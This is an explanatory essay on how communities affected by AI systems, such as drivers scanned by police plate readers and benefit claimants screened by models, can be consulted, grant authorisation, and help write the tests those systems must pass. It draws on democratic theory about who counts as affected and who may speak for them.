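# AI systems and the communities they affect: who should be consulted, who should authorise, and how affected people can write the tests

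## How does an AI system affect a community, and what say can the community have?

Public participation in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of giving people outside the companies and agencies that make and run AI systems a say in how those systems work, or whether anyone may use them. It borrows from older arguments about town planning and workplace technology. It concerns affected parties, the people whose interests an AI system's outputs or actions change, whether or not they use it themselves. They often bear the effects together as a community, which here means people who share a place, language, health condition or dependence on one service, such as the tenants of a housing estate or kidney patients scattered across a country.

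### Deciding, advising, watching, acting

Some AI systems make decisions about people or rank them. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, for staff to review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff will make all the decisions (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026), but the model helps determine whose claims they review. A month earlier, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had denied using AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud referral, but the same answer lists these reviews among the measures against fraud and error, and a claimant under review may not feel the difference. Wrong flags can harm people with or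 without AI. HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped the child benefit of 23,000 families because of data that falsely showed them emigrating, after it had dropped a check against payroll records, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*.

Other systems only give advice, which the user is free to ignore, but the risk of following it can fall on someone who has no choice. For example, a parent asks a health chatbot at night whether a baby's fever needs a doctor. If the chatbot replies that it can wait until morning and the parent waits, the baby carries the risk.

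Police use automated licence plate readers to monitor passing cars. A camera photographs each car, and software reads the plate number, stores it with the time and place, and compares it with a "hot list" of vehicles that the police want to find. A match alerts a patrol car. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports 210,568,103 plate readings by the city's police cameras in August and September 2025. Nearly all of these readings were of people who were simply driving somewhere.

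Finally, a system can act with no person between its decision and the effect. A self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian or fails to. A software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, books, buys, deletes or sends things on computers that may belong to someone else. The people affected have little time to object, because the decision takes effect immediately.

The four overlap. For example, a licence plate reader scans every passing car, its alert flags one of them, and a police officer decides what to do next.

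### Who builds, who pays, who gets stopped

The plate-reading cameras in Los Angeles show how many parties one system can have. The developers are Motorola Solutions, Flock Safety and Axon, which build the cameras and the software. The police department is the deployer, which puts the system to use. The users are the officers who receive the alerts and the investigators who search the database. The person decided about is the driver whose plate matches. The bystanders include passengers and all the other people whose plates the cameras store.

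Some people pay for a system without fitting any of these roles. The Inspector General found that donations from local homeowners' associations had bought 49 of the pole-mounted cameras, all in West Los Angeles. These cameras read the plates of everyone who drives through the area.

During the two months of the review, officers confirmed 161 alerts from in-car cameras as accurate matches, then found that the cars were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles, roughly two for every one where the car was not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats the 161 as people whom police pulled over. The review found only that officers investigated and the vehicles turned out not to be stolen, which does not establish that every case involved a stop. When police do stop a car after an alert, the stop is often "high-risk", with backup, air support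 and an order to get out of the car. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that in February 2026, officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint after a camera misread their plate, while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car.

The driver is not a party to any of the agreements, and so cannot choose another product as a customer could, or decline the terms of service as a user could, without giving up driving. The agreements did not protect the city especially well either. A 2023 memorandum allowed Flock to use recordings for any purpose, and a 2025 one had no provision for data breaches or other liability that Flock might cause. The Inspector General found no written agreement on security for the Axon data that officers search through Flock's application.

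Markets do sometimes respond to the people affected. Several American cities have cancelled their Flock contracts, and Los Angeles let its own expire, as 404 Media reported. But the customer in each case was a public body under pressure from audits and public complaints, so any influence drivers had came from being citizens.

Ordinary product research does not fill the gap either. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation with technology companies among its members, observes that such research tends to concentrate on existing or likely users, usually the largest group of them, and often begins when the design is nearly finished. The organisation's *Making AI Inclusive* says developers also need input from non-users whom a system affects. That adds many people, and leaves a developer with customers in forty countries unsure where to stop. *Going public*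 (2023), a study of commercial AI laboratories, raises the same difficulty about what a laboratory means by "the public" when its technology affects many publics at once. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, but this does not fully settle whom to consult.

### From notice to control

A community's say over an AI system can range from very little to a great deal. The plate readers can illustrate five distinct degrees.

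| Degree of say | What people can do | With plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that the system exists and what it does | Police publish their policy on using the data |
| Consultation | Give their views before someone else decides | Residents speak at a hearing |
| Joint design | Negotiate how the system will work | Residents and police agree how long to keep the data |
| Authorisation | Refuse, and so keep the system out of use | No camera goes up without the community's consent |
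| Control | Run the system and set its terms | A residents' body owns the cameras and the records |

The scale comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), probably the best-known work on the subject. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen many officials claim to have involved the residents. She defines participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it.

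Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on a committee to win their support. In therapy, they treat the residents as the problem. Her example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. Instead of investigating the hospital, the local agency invited him to child-care classes. The next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, are what she calls tokenism. In placation, residents get a few seats on a board, but the old powerholders keep the majority or the final word. Real power begins at partnership, where the two sides negotiate and neither can change the rules alone. The top two rungs are delegated power, where citizens hold the dominant say over a programme, and citizen control, where they govern it.

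Arnstein objects that consultation alone gives no assurance that anyone will act on what people say. In New Haven, Connecticut, an official demonstrated "participation" to 300 residents by asking for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. People also answer within the options they know about. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted playgrounds for toddlers, but Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Consulting a community about an AI system has the same problem if nobody mentions that the community could do without one. Arnstein also reports a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed on new credit institutions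 instead.

Residents in Philadelphia gained more say by rejecting a plan that the city had written without them and rewriting the section on their own role. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for an organisation and staff of their own, and a right to review plans and negotiate differences before the plans went to the city council, which kept the final veto. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents brought this about.

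The ladder has no separate rung for authorisation. It includes vetoes under partnership and delegated power, but it helps to consider them separately, because the power to refuse a system differs from the power to shape it. A community with a veto but no part in the design can only accept or reject what the developer offers. If it helps with the design but has no veto, its work may still be overruled at the end.

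Arnstein acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs on the ladder, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She also listed serious arguments against community control: it may cost more, split up public services, reward opportunists, or hand people an institution without the money to run it. One might add that a higher rung is not better for everybody. If the homeowners of West Los Angeles had full control of their cameras, for example, the people driving through would be no better off.

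Later writers have mostly kept the ladder's order but changed its tone. *A Model and Tool for Community Engagement Case Study* (2022) applies a five-step scale to a heritage site: informing, consulting, involving, collaborating and empowering. The scale has no steps for sham participation, so it suits an agency planning an exercise better than a resident judging one. For AI, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) distinguishes four modes of participation, from consulting to ownership. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) proposes a shorter ladder of information, consent and agency, and argues that people one step removed from a system need these as much as those closest to it.

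There is little dispute that communities currently have limited say over AI systems. *The Right to AI* (2025) says users are at best informed or consulted, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists the typical forms as user surveys, one-off consultations, and transparency reports that create no enforceable right to influence anything. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that such exercises can do harm by hiding an unequal relationship behind a show of consent. Partnership on AI writes that communities would ideally have the authority to reject harmful technologies, but that this is not currently the case.

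Los Angeles is again a typical example. The Inspector General's *Public Listening Session* (2026) invited residents to speak about the plate readers by video call at 4 p.m. on Thursday, 30 July, and to send written comments until 6 August. The police already had nearly 2,000 cameras. The session was more than a formality, because the office had recommended that the department suspend new cameras and contracts until the public had been heard. But it was still consultation, since residents gave their views and others would decide. Some American cities go further and require the elected council to vote before the police acquire surveillance equipment.

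### What a test consists of

A community can also have a say in a less visible way, by writing the test. A test, or evaluation, of an AI system has four parts. The inputs are the questions, images or situations that the tester puts to the system. The rubric describes in writing what a good response looks like. The scorer may be a panel of people, a program that checks for the exact answer, or an automated judge, which is a language model that scores another model's responses against the rubric. The pass mark is the score below which the system should not go into use. *Testing the AI*, People Powered's guide for people who run public participation, describes benchmarks as a standard rubric that lets evaluators score many models in the same way. One of its examples, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions. Many benchmarks rank models without setting a pass mark, so someone else has to decide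 what is good enough.

Each of these parts involves a choice, and the choices determine what counts as failure. Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates, according to the Institute for Justice. The inputs are passing cars, and the rubric is whether the camera read the plate correctly. The 161 Los Angeles alerts came from Axon's in-car cameras, not Flock's, but a test of this design would score all 161 as successes because the cameras read the plates correctly. The hot list was wrong, often because nobody had removed a car after it was recovered.

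Whether errors are counted per plate or per alert matters as much. The Institute for Justice also reports that in Roseville, California, the cameras had misread the plate in 71 per cent of 1,427 alerts over two years. Both this figure and 93 per cent accuracy can be true. Suppose, using numbers invented to fit, that a million cars pass and 20 of them are on the hot list. The camera reads 93 per cent of plates correctly, so it raises about 19 true alerts. It also misreads about 70,000 of the other plates, if every failure is a misreading and not a blank. If one misreading in 1,500 happens to match a plate on the list, there are 47 false alerts, or 71 per cent of the total. The developer measures accuracy per plate, but a driver stopped at gunpoint would measure it per alert or per stop.

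A driver's test would need other inputs too, such as hot-list entries for cars that police have already returned to their owners. Of 27 wrongful stops, detentions and arrests that the Institute for Justice reviewed, about a third were due to machine error; in the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misread the system's output. These proportions are rough, because the institute, a campaigning law firm suing cities over these cameras, drew its cases from press reports and court records, which favour dramatic ones. Still, a test of the camera alone would miss most of these cases. In a response to the Inspector General's review, quoted by 404 Media, the Los Angeles police said wrong flags were generally due to delays in updating records that are outside the department's control. That may well be true, but it also involves a decision to treat those records as outside the system.

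Benefit screening shows the same divergence. The department was answering a member of Parliament who had asked how many claims AI referred for investigation, what share of those investigators upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, which in British equality law includes race, sex and disability. The department denied making such referrals, so it had no rates to report. UK Parliament records that it instead gave a savings target of £14.6 billion and a fraud level of 2.2 per cent. Those are reasonable things for a government to measure, but a claimant would want to know how many people with correct claims had to go through a review, and whether disabled people went through more of these reviews.

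The developer's test is still useful, since a plate-reading camera has to be able to read plates. But a system can pass that test and still fail the people it acts on, who will have trouble proving the failure if the rubric doesn't cover it. Three questions therefore need to be settled for any such system: who decides whether it is used, who is owed an answer when it does harm, and who writes the test.

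## Who counts as affected?

Before people can have a say over an AI system, somebody has to decide who is entitled to one, and that decision often determines the result. An invented city, for example, pays a housing benefit and plans to use a model to pick out claims for review. It stops payments while a review is open. This affects claimants most directly, but relatives who care for some of them fill in the extra forms and lend them money for food. Landlords receive rent late, and a few stop letting to claimants. Some families lose their homes and move to the next town, where rents are lower and another council has to house them. Which of these people should have a say, and how much?

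### The people cannot choose the people

Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. A democracy settles disputes by a vote of the people, or demos, but it cannot settle who belongs to the demos that way, because somebody must first decide who votes on that question. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had already written in 1956 that "the people cannot decide unless somebody decides who are the people" (quoted in *Democratic inclusion*, Bauböck 2018). Our city could hold a referendum on whether to consult the next town, but that town's residents could not vote in it.

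Whelan concluded that democracy has a limit here, and that admitting this might moderate the excessive claims people make for democracy. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooked the difference between democracy as a method of making decisions and democracy as an ideal. The reply has some force, because we can still use an ideal to work out who the voters ought to be, even though a method can't start until the voters are in place.

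City governments inherit their boundaries and rarely think about them. The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle Adieu* that living near one another was only ever a proxy for what matters morally, and has become a worse one. It is a poor proxy in our city, where a resident who never claims benefits has less at stake in the model than a family that moved to the next town last month with a review still open.

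### Everyone it might affect

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the law code of the emperor Justinian, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. Some residents of a city would vote on schools but not on zoning, and others the reverse. People who paid more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had suggested to Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because of what those elections did to his country.

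Goodin (2007) argues that the principle is circular if we take it literally. Suppose the city gives a say to everyone its decision actually affects. Who is affected depends on what the city decides. Landlords, for example, lose rent if payments stop during a review but are hardly affected if payments continue. But what the city decides depends on who takes part, so it can't use the decision's effects to choose the participants.

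The natural fix is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. Goodin accepts this much, since people can lose from what a government rejects as well as from what it does. But the options depend on who wrote the agenda. The council might have considered abolishing the benefit, or running a joint scheme with the next town, and those options would have affected other people. So the demos must include everyone who would probably gain or lose from "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", in the words that Bauböck quotes. For a body with wide powers, that is almost everyone alive. Goodin accepts this conclusion, and Fung and Gray describe him as favouring a vote for everyone in the world, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

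A housing department would find Goodin's reading hard to apply. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* grants that it is the only coherent reading, but adds that a principle read so widely can no longer be used to draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. Bauböck thinks Goodin has assumed the conclusion, because a global demos follows directly from the premise that everyone on earth has a legitimate interest in setting the agenda.

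In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), the political philosopher David Owen defends the narrower reading, on which only actual effects count, provided that we measure the effects of every option in a set and not only the one finally chosen. Landlords then belong on the list if stopping payments is one of the options, even if it isn't chosen. This makes the list finite, and an official could write it.

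The drawback is that whoever sets the options also shapes the list of affected people. If the city asks only which of two models to buy, and both stop payments during a review, landlords lose the same amount either way and drop off the list. Claimants also drop off if the two models flag the same people. A city that wants a complete list therefore has to include the option of using no model.

### Everyone it binds

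A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to those who are bound or coerced by a decision, not to everyone it touches. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser defends a version in *Disputing the Methods of Justice*, in which the people who owe one another justice in a given matter are those jointly subject to the relevant structures of governance. She worries about misframing, the injustice of drawing a boundary so that some people cannot even bring their complaint. Fraser (2009) points out in *Disputing the Subject of Justice* that excluded people may have a vote somewhere else, but they still suffer this injustice if the place where they can vote has no power over what harms them. The family in the next town is in roughly that position.

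One of Fraser's opponents in that lecture is David Miller, an Oxford theorist of nationality who thinks justice has its strongest support among people who share a nation. Fraser grants that such views are realistic, since they fit existing institutions and the way many people see themselves. But she objects that someone who starts from existing membership can never ask whether that membership is itself unfair.

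Applying subjection to the city gives a short list of affected people. It includes claimants, because they must answer the city's letters or lose their money. A carer who manages and signs for a claim is arguably bound too, but one who only lends money for food is not. Landlords count only if the city can compel them to hand over tenancy records. The next town does not count, even though it may end up housing dozens of families.

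Even this list is indefinite, because "subject" can mean two things. Bauböck takes it to mean subject to a government's institutions, and in that sense nearly everyone who lives in a territory is equally subject, even if particular decisions affect them unequally. On this reading, the principle again includes the city's general population, most of whom will never encounter the model. If "subject" means subject to this particular decision, the principle includes only the claimants and a few carers. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) devote part of *Enfranchising all subjected* to finding the most credible account of what it means to be subject to the law.

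The best-known dispute about subjection concerns borders. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that we cannot tell whether a state may close its borders on its own authority until we know to whom it owes a justification. He thinks it owes one to everyone its border regime coerces, including the foreigners it keeps out. Miller replies that turning a migrant away is not coercion, because it merely removes one destination from the migrant's options. Abizadeh (2010) responds to Miller in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. Bauböck observes that even if Miller is right about migrants in general, refugees and many others have no solid alternatives.

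The same argument could easily arise in a benefits office. A city might say that nobody has to claim, so a review only attaches a condition to an offer. That may be fair to a claimant with savings, but it is a weak answer to one who would be evicted without the benefit.

The all-subjected principle also fits public authorities better than companies. The feverish baby whose parent trusts a chatbot is not governed by the company that runs the chatbot, yet has more at stake in the answer than anyone else. Fraser's phrase "structures of governance" might cover a company whose terms people cannot avoid, but hardly a single piece of bad advice. The all-affected principle is more useful for privately run systems, and Fung and Gray note that many of its defenders apply it to companies, charities and even individuals.

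### Reasons for some, a vote for others

Owen gives the two principles different roles, rather than treating them as rival ways to decide who gets a vote. He examines two arguments for enfranchising everyone affected, one based on how people's interests interlock and the other on the need to keep track of power. He concludes that neither establishes a right to vote, though both support a duty to justify the decision to the people it affects. On his account, the demos of an existing polity consists of the people subject to it. The affected have one larger role at an earlier stage, when they decide whether to form a polity in the first place.

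Bauböck further distinguishes three groups by what they can claim. People whom a decision affects, inside or outside the border, can claim a hearing before it is made and reasons for it. People under a government's coercive power can also claim equal protection and the means to contest what it does, through courts, ombudsmen and protest. The vote belongs to citizens, who have a stake in the community's self-government.

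This works fairly well for the city. Landlords, unpaid carers and the next town's council get a hearing before the city adopts the model and an explanation afterwards. Claimants, including non-citizens who cannot vote, get both, plus a right to challenge a flag. The two towns don't need to form one electorate, which Bauböck would oppose because the larger town would outvote the smaller. For decisions with serious effects across a border, he would prefer to require separate majorities on each side. That would in effect give the neighbour a veto, and he admits it would be hard to win political support for it. For benefit screening, the neighbouring town seems more likely to get a seat on a consultative body.

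The division of labour leaves out how much influence each group has. Suppose the city has 1,000 adult citizens, of whom 100 claim the benefit. All of them can vote, so the claimants are not excluded, but they can still lose 900 to 100 every time. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) argues that when it seems wrong for a decision to affect people who had no part in it, the wrong may lie in inequality rather than exclusion. The claimants' position suggests something similar, since being included does them little good.

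### Power in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes. A person's stake is the difference that the choice between the options makes to their interests, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand as human flourishing and not just money. Strong feelings about the decision do not increase a person's stake. Power can be a vote, a veto or a right to leave. On this view, "one person, one vote" is the special case in which everyone has about the same at stake, as in a general election.

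Suppose each of the 900 other residents has a stake of 1, for the small saving in tax, and each of the 100 claimants has a stake of 20. The claimants then hold 2,000 units of weight and the other residents 900, which gives claimants about 69 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent under equal votes. If everyone votes for their own interest, they adopt the model by 900 to 100 under equal voting but reject it by 2,000 to 900 under weighted voting.

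Brighouse and Fleurbaey back the rule with arguments from respect and autonomy. They say that equal power shows little respect to people who then have to submit to the will of the unconcerned. They also give a short theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a concave function, meaning one that rises ever more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Each person's voting weight is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). The total weight behind x is then the sum of people's gains from choosing x over y, and the total weight behind y is the sum of their losses. Option x therefore wins exactly when the sum of f(I) across the population is higher under x. Because every option has a single total, the votes cannot form a cycle, as they can under simple majority rule when one majority prefers A to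 B, another B to C and a third C to A.

The weight of a loss depends heavily on the function f. If f is the square root, a loss that takes a poor tenant from 100 to 81 has a weight of 1, since the roots are 10 and 9. The same loss of 19 takes a landlord from 10,000 to 9,981 and has a weight of about 0.095. A landlord with forty flats may therefore lose more money than any claimant and still have the smaller stake, which is one answer to Dahl's worry about taxpayers.

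Even when stakes can be measured this precisely, a vote is still needed, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to people, not which way they lean. Some claimants may want the model, perhaps because the city promises to pay unflagged claims faster. If 30 of the 100 claimants side with the other residents, the model passes by 1,500 weighted votes to 1,400. Weighting gives claimants a strong voice, but they can outvote the other residents only if enough of them agree.

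In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), the political theorists Kim Angell and Robert Huseby accept proportionality but reject this way of measuring it. They would weight each vote by how far the decision affects the voter's interests, without using the weights to promote social justice. They object that badly off voters may use their extra weight to elect someone who makes them worse off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly concede this risk and hope that good public deliberation will reduce it. Angell and Huseby also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's approach would give two equally well-off people equal weight even if the decision mattered hugely to one and barely to the other. That seems to be a misreading, since the weight in the theorem is the difference the decision makes.

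Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people disagree about what justice requires, and in a democracy they are supposed to settle such disagreements together. Whoever chooses f has already decided how much extra the poor should count, which is much of what the two sides in a dispute over benefits disagree about.

Whoever measures the stakes can decide the vote. The example gives claimants a stake of 20. With a stake of 10 they would hold 53 per cent of the weight, and with a stake of 8 they would hold 47 per cent, so an official could change the result by lowering an estimate by two points. Neither the city, which wants the savings, nor the claimants are disinterested. An independent assessor would need to know, for every person, how many interests the decision affects, how much they matter to that person and how badly the decision affects them. Collecting all this would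 feel to claimants like another means test, and Angell and Huseby acknowledge that it might intrude too far on people's privacy.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not propose running a city on such numbers, and nobody should try. They consider it essential that power rise with stakes, but not that it match them exactly. Institutions already do this roughly. Fung and Gray's example is parent–teacher associations, which are open to the parents and teachers of one school but not to the whole neighbourhood. The city could do something similar by reserving most of the seats on a review panel for claimants. It would still need to defend that share in public, preferably before anyone knew how the panel would vote.

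### Drawing up the list

An official with a deadline needs a rough test. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire. When a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, something may be wrong and somebody should look into it. Four criteria help to decide where to set the tripwire, but they do not replace any legal definition of a stakeholder.

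Affected people should be ranked first by severity, judged by the worst plausible result for one person rather than the average. A model that gives every claimant an extra hour of paperwork and causes five of them to lose their homes has a mild average effect. Those five belong at the top of the list, even though nobody can name them in advance.

Reversibility is easy to overrate because a system's direct effect can often be reversed even when its consequences cannot. The city can quickly repay six months of withheld benefit, but it cannot restore a tenancy that has gone to someone else or a school place near the old address. The test is whether a successful appeal would put the person back where they started, given how long appeals really take.

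Developers like the ability to leave best as a criterion, since an unhappy customer can always switch. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that being able to leave can replace having a say, but only in large anonymous groups whose decisions don't have to reflect people's interests in much detail. Elsewhere, they argue, it makes a say more effective but doesn't replace it. Easier divorce, for example, may have improved how married couples negotiate. They also think that people who make this argument tend to forget what others would lose by leaving, such as workers' wages. In the city, a landlord can let to someone else, but a claimant can leave only by giving up the benefit, which is the harm the claimant fears, and a daughter caring for her father cannot leave at all.

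Cumulative exposure is the criterion that assessments of a single system are most likely to miss. Suppose a claimant with a correct claim has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful review each year. Over ten years the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent, if the years are independent. They probably are not, because whatever led the model to flag a claimant last year is likely to do so again. In that case, most claimants are never wrongly reviewed and a few are wrongly reviewed nearly every year. The same few may also be subject to a tenant-screening score and a police camera, each run by an organisation that considers its own effect small. Fung and Gray mention repeated interaction, which these people have, as one sign of a relationship that ought to confer influence.

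Ranking the city's groups by these four criteria gives a different order from ranking them by size or money. Claimants come first on all four. Landlords are numerous and well organised, but for most of them the loss is modest, recoverable and avoidable, so a hearing is probably enough. Carers are the most likely to be forgotten, because the city's files list claimants and their landlords but not the relative who spends every Sunday on the forms. To reach carers, the city has to ask claimants who helps them. The next town's council is easy to find, so the city only has to invite it.

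The first list will contain mistakes, since some effects appear only once the system is in use. The city will learn of people nobody had thought of through appeals, complaints and calls to advice lines, and should add them to the list as it does.

### People only the model can group

A harder case is a group that did not exist until the software sorted people into it. Suppose the model tends to flag claimants who have moved twice in eighteen months, pay their rent in cash and live with someone who has a different surname. They don't share a neighbourhood, language or illness, and have no reason to suspect that they have anything in common. Each receives a letter about one claim and may well think they were unlucky.

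Such a group starts with almost no political strength. Brighouse and Fleurbaey list association among the sources of influence over a decision, and note that its returns increase because groups above a critical mass gain momentum and access to the media. People who cannot find one another never reach that mass. The usual checks for discrimination may also miss them. If the system wrongly flags men and women at the same rate, and disabled and non-disabled people at the same rate, a table of error rates by sex and disability will show no disparity.

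Only the city and the developer hold the data that would reveal the group, so they should be the ones to find it. Before launch, they can run the model on old claims with known outcomes, look for clusters of people whom it wrongly flags more often than others, and describe in plain words what those people share. A claimant or an advice worker can recognise the group from "people who move often and pay in cash", but not from a list of the model's variables. Some clusters will appear by chance, so it makes sense to check them against a second batch of claims before announcing them.

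The city then has to reach the members without exposing them. It cannot publish their names, and a claimant may not want strangers to know about the claim. But it can forward an invitation from an advice charity, and those who want to meet can reply to the charity directly. It is also unclear who could speak for people who have never met. The search has to start again whenever the developer updates the model, because a new version may flag a different set of people.

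## Who may speak for the people affected?

A city with 100 benefit claimants could ask all of them about its screening model, but one with 40,000 will hear from only a few, and the rest will have to accept what those few say. Five kinds of spokesperson are common.

| Who speaks | Who picks them | Why others might accept them | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected council | Voters | Voters can remove them | The majority outvotes the people affected, some of whom have no vote |
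| Randomly selected citizens' panel | A lottery, adjusted to match the population | The panel resembles the public, and nobody chose its members for their views | The worst affected are few or absent |
| Civil-society organisation | Its own members, trustees or founders | It knows the people and their cases | Leaders speak for people who never chose them |
| Standing advisory board | Usually the agency it advises | Members learn the subject and have regular access | Capture: the board comes to serve the agency |
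| People who have lived through the harm | Whoever organises the consultation | They know how the harm happens, and they bear it | One token seat stands for thousands of people |

Many consultations combine several ways of choosing representatives. For example, an elected council appoints a board, the board invites a charity, and the charity brings a claimant. That claimant may be excellent, but other claimants had no say in who was chosen.

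### Elected councils

People can vote out a councillor whose actions they dislike. Councils can also act on what they hear, unlike most of the other spokespeople. In September 2026 the council of Albany, California, rejected a new contract for licence plate cameras, even though it would have reduced their number. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that residents' concerns included privacy and immigration enforcement. In San Diego, one more councillor came out against the cameras in October, which created a majority against them (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to drop Flock, the camera company, according to a newspaper story that PANA, a local organisation that works with refugees, reposted as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). San Diego residents already had experience from ending an earlier $30 million scheme for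 cameras in streetlights.

Oakland's council voted 7–1 in December 2025 to keep nearly 300 Flock cameras under a $2.25 million contract. Eight months later, nobody had signed it, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026).

An election picks one person to decide about everything, so a claimant who likes a councillor's record on rents cannot vote separately on the benefit model. Claimants are usually too few to win such a vote anyway. Non-citizens and people who only drive through the area have no vote. Indigenous governments are a separate case because they hold their own consent rights.

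Detroit shows how hard it can be to tell whom a councillor is speaking for. In September 2020 its council voted to renew a police facial recognition contract, after residents had campaigned against the technology at several hearings. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compares two of the speakers. Tawana Petty, an organiser, said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained a vote in favour by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference among several, and then gave more weight to the others.

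That seems a fair description of the debate, but crime victims are affected people too. Detroit is a majority-Black city, so Petty and Tate could both claim to speak for Black residents. The election gave Tate the authority to decide, but it didn't show whether Tate or Petty was right about what Black residents wanted.

### Organisations and their proxies

Developers often contact charities, patients' groups and unions first, partly because they are easy to find. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outsiders and interviewed five researchers who had run such projects. Researchers usually started the recruitment, and most of it went through organisations. They mainly recruited the system's users or the workers who produce its data, which leaves out most of the people a system merely acts on. For example, one project on a tool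 for healthcare workers did not recruit patients.

All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One knew a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without getting a single collaboration. Another made cold calls anyway, because relying on existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they also found their interviewees through personal networks, which may have biased the sample and suggests that the habit is hard to break.

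An organisation's best claim to speak for affected people is its knowledge of their cases. An advice charity that has handled 500 appeals has seen more ways for a review to go wrong than any single claimant has. Unions can also claim to speak for their members because, unlike a charity's clients, members usually elect their leaders and can refuse to work. Pandey and Saxena point to the Scandinavian UTOPIA project, an early attempt to involve workers in designing their own technology, which produced a legal agreement backed by a union's authority.

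Organisations also have their own interests. Partnership on AI notes that a non-profit may work with a technology company for money, or refuse because the work would damage its reputation or distract from its main purpose. Informal groups are harder to judge because they may have no clear leader, or one nobody appointed. A developer can at least ask how many people the group consulted on this question, and what happens when those people disagree with the person speaking for them.

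*Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the consultancy SocietyInside, uses "proxy" for someone who can speak about a group's experiences without belonging to it. The framework, which drew on input from more than 300 people and groups, counts charities, academics, relatives and carers as proxies. Sometimes a proxy is the only option, as with a baby who has a fever. But the framework also charts how much an AI system affects different groups and how much they can influence it. It places advocacy organisations and researchers at high influence and low impact, and migrants facing risk assessment at a border at low influence and high impact.

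Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, relied on proxies when it introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment after someone calls its hotline. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. When Pandey and Saxena checked who the "external stakeholders" were, they found no affected family recorded as a participant in any of the official documents. The county's process evaluation lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Some parents may have attended without being recorded. But in separate research, affected families had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment, and the official documents never record the county hearing and considering this objection. The professionals' recorded questions were narrower, such as whether the tool would collect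 new data.

### Standing advisory boards

Some of the most detailed evidence on permanent boards comes from American policing. Julian Clark and Barry Friedman studied them for the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, which published the results as *Community Advisory Boards*. This was part of a larger study, *Beyond the Conversation*, which began with a national survey of police departments and community groups. In autumn 2018 researchers visited five cities where police and residents worked together unusually closely. From early 2019 the Policing Project and volunteer lawyers from Latham & Watkins visited more cities to study advisory boards and interview people. The Policing Project (2020) describes the research on boards as qualitative, so it can show how boards go wrong, but not how much a budget or a better charter would improve one.

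Police departments often set up a community advisory board after a scandal, such as the shooting of an unarmed person. The chief usually recruits the members, who are unpaid and whose advice is not binding. According to the *Overview of Community Advisory Boards*, the boards pass messages between police and residents, give the chief feedback on ideas, and publicise events. In a crisis they can also lend the department legitimacy, which is useful to the police whether or not the board has changed anything. Clark and Friedman found that many boards had serious deficiencies, and that departments too often created them to appear committed to working with the public without really doing so.

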